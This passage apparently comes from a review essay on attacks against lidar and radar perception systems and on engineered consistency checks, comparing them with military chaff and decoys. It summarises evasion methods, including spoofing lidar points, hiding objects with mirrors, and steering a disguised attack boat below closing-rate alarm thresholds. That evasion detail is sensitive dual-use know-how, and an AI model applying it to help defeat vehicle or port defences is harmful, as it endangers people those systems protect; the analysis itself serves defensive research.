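Checks can also give attackers a new target. Hallyburton and colleagues put false points behind a real car so that pulses seemed to have passed through it, and CARLO then deleted the car. This worked about 40 percent of the time at 50 metres. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that removes an object's lidar points. CARLO can't correct this because it examines only the objects that the model reports. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) had already proposed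 finding objects that the model misses by searching for shadows with no reported object in front of them.

The physical evidence for the frustum attack is limited. Hallyburton and colleagues moved false points back and forth behind a real car, but the laser and the target lidar were both stationary. Against a moving vehicle, the attacker would have to keep the laser aimed at the sensor.

### Making an attack boat behave like a fishing boat

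The lidar checks failed because the attacker could falsify the measurement they relied on. In Reifschneider's study, the attacker can disguise the boat but can't falsify the radar track. A disguised boat is a realistic threat, since Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked ships with converted fishing boats, some carrying dummies as crew.

The check has two limits for each type of boat, one on its speed and one on its closing rate, or how fast it approaches the port. For recreational boats these are 21.9 and 10.9 knots. A simple speed limit caught only 12 percent of disguised boats that approached directly at 15 to 20 knots, because many recreational boats go that fast. The limit on closing rate caught 94 to 95 percent, because recreational boats rarely head straight for a berth at that speed. The two limits also did better than several statistical models fitted to the same traffic.

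An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them, but only by approaching more slowly. A boat at 45 knots covers the last 6 nautical miles in under 8 minutes, while one that keeps its closing rate below 10.9 knots needs about 31. A boat disguised as a fishing vessel is allowed 14.1 knots and needs about 24. The attacker can also spiral inwards and turn towards the port one mile out, which leaves the defender about half a minute of warning.

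All the attacks were simulated. Reifschneider used the positions that ships broadcast instead of radar tracks, and assumed that the system always matches the boat on camera to the right track. If a hundred pleasure boats approached a port in a day, the check would raise about 12 false alarms. Reifschneider recommends using it to alert people to suspicious boats, but advises against letting it trigger an attack automatically. In their review of attacks on cars, Khan and colleagues identified a lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors, and the check still begins to fill that gap.

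### Back to chaff and decoys

Engineered checks have the advantage that designers can list the conditions under which they fail, which nobody can do for a learned model. Hau and colleagues, for example, say that Shadow-Catcher is reliable only within 10 metres, and that no defence would work if an attacker could inject points as densely as the lidar records them. But an opponent can read such a list too, and armed forces have spent eighty years building equipment that creates conditions of this kind. Chaff returns a real echo, and inflatable vehicles with heaters and radar reflectors match the size, temperature and echo of real ones.

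Some of the newer attacks closely resemble the older ones. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated one car following another on a motorway. The tracking software ignored sudden jumps in position, so they moved false points away from the car ahead a little at a time. After five steps in one second, the software's track showed the car ahead speeding away. Range-gate pull-off deceives a tracking radar in the same way.

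Lidar can also be jammed. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who flood the sensor with laser pulses at a much higher rate than its own. Designers have tried varying the timing of the sensor's pulses or giving each pulse a recognisable signature, much as radar designers did, but neither is enough. The paper proposes another learned model as the solution.

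An attacker may need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses a mirror to hide real objects from a lidar or create false ones. The false objects don't appear in the camera image, but the system can't treat every mismatch between camera and lidar as an attack, because cameras also miss real objects in poor light. *MirrorGuard* (November 2026) presents a software defence that removes the false points.

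A check can therefore make deception more expensive without preventing it. Suppose a printed pattern costs $200 and a full-size heated decoy costs $20,000. A check that only the decoy can pass makes each false target a hundred times more expensive, and the opponent also needs trucks and crews to move the decoys. That may well limit how many the opponent can use. But the system still makes the same error with the decoy as it would have made with the pattern, and if the decoy draws a missile worth $150,000, the opponent still gains from the exchange.

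### How the components do on the four tests

Randomized smoothing fails the first test because its guarantee doesn't cover patterns large enough to work on real vehicles. Fixed rules reduce what an attacker gains from fooling the model, but the same methods still fool it. Physical checks do better when they use a measurement that the attacker can't easily falsify. A flat pattern can't change a boat's radar track or the measured distance to a tank, but decoys, nets and jammers keep most of their value.

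On the second test, the frustum attack needed no new equipment, only a change to the laser's delay setting. The disguised boats need only a new route and a lower speed. A force that had relied entirely on printed patterns would have to change more, because it would need a stock of physical decoys and people to operate them.

CARLO initially favours the defender because it takes less than a hundredth of a second per vehicle and needs no new sensor. False alarms are the larger burden, and an opponent can cause more of them with cheap decoys that only just fail the check.

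How long the advantage lasts depends on the condition the check relies on. The frustum attack appeared a year after CARLO and ten months after Shadow-Catcher. Both defences assumed an attacker with 200 false points, but *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reported injecting more than 16,000, using radio waves instead of a laser, though on a different lidar. A limit on closing rate should last longer because it doesn't depend on the attacker's electronics. A boat disguised as a pleasure craft has to take half an hour over the last six miles or risk setting off the alarm, however powerful its engine.
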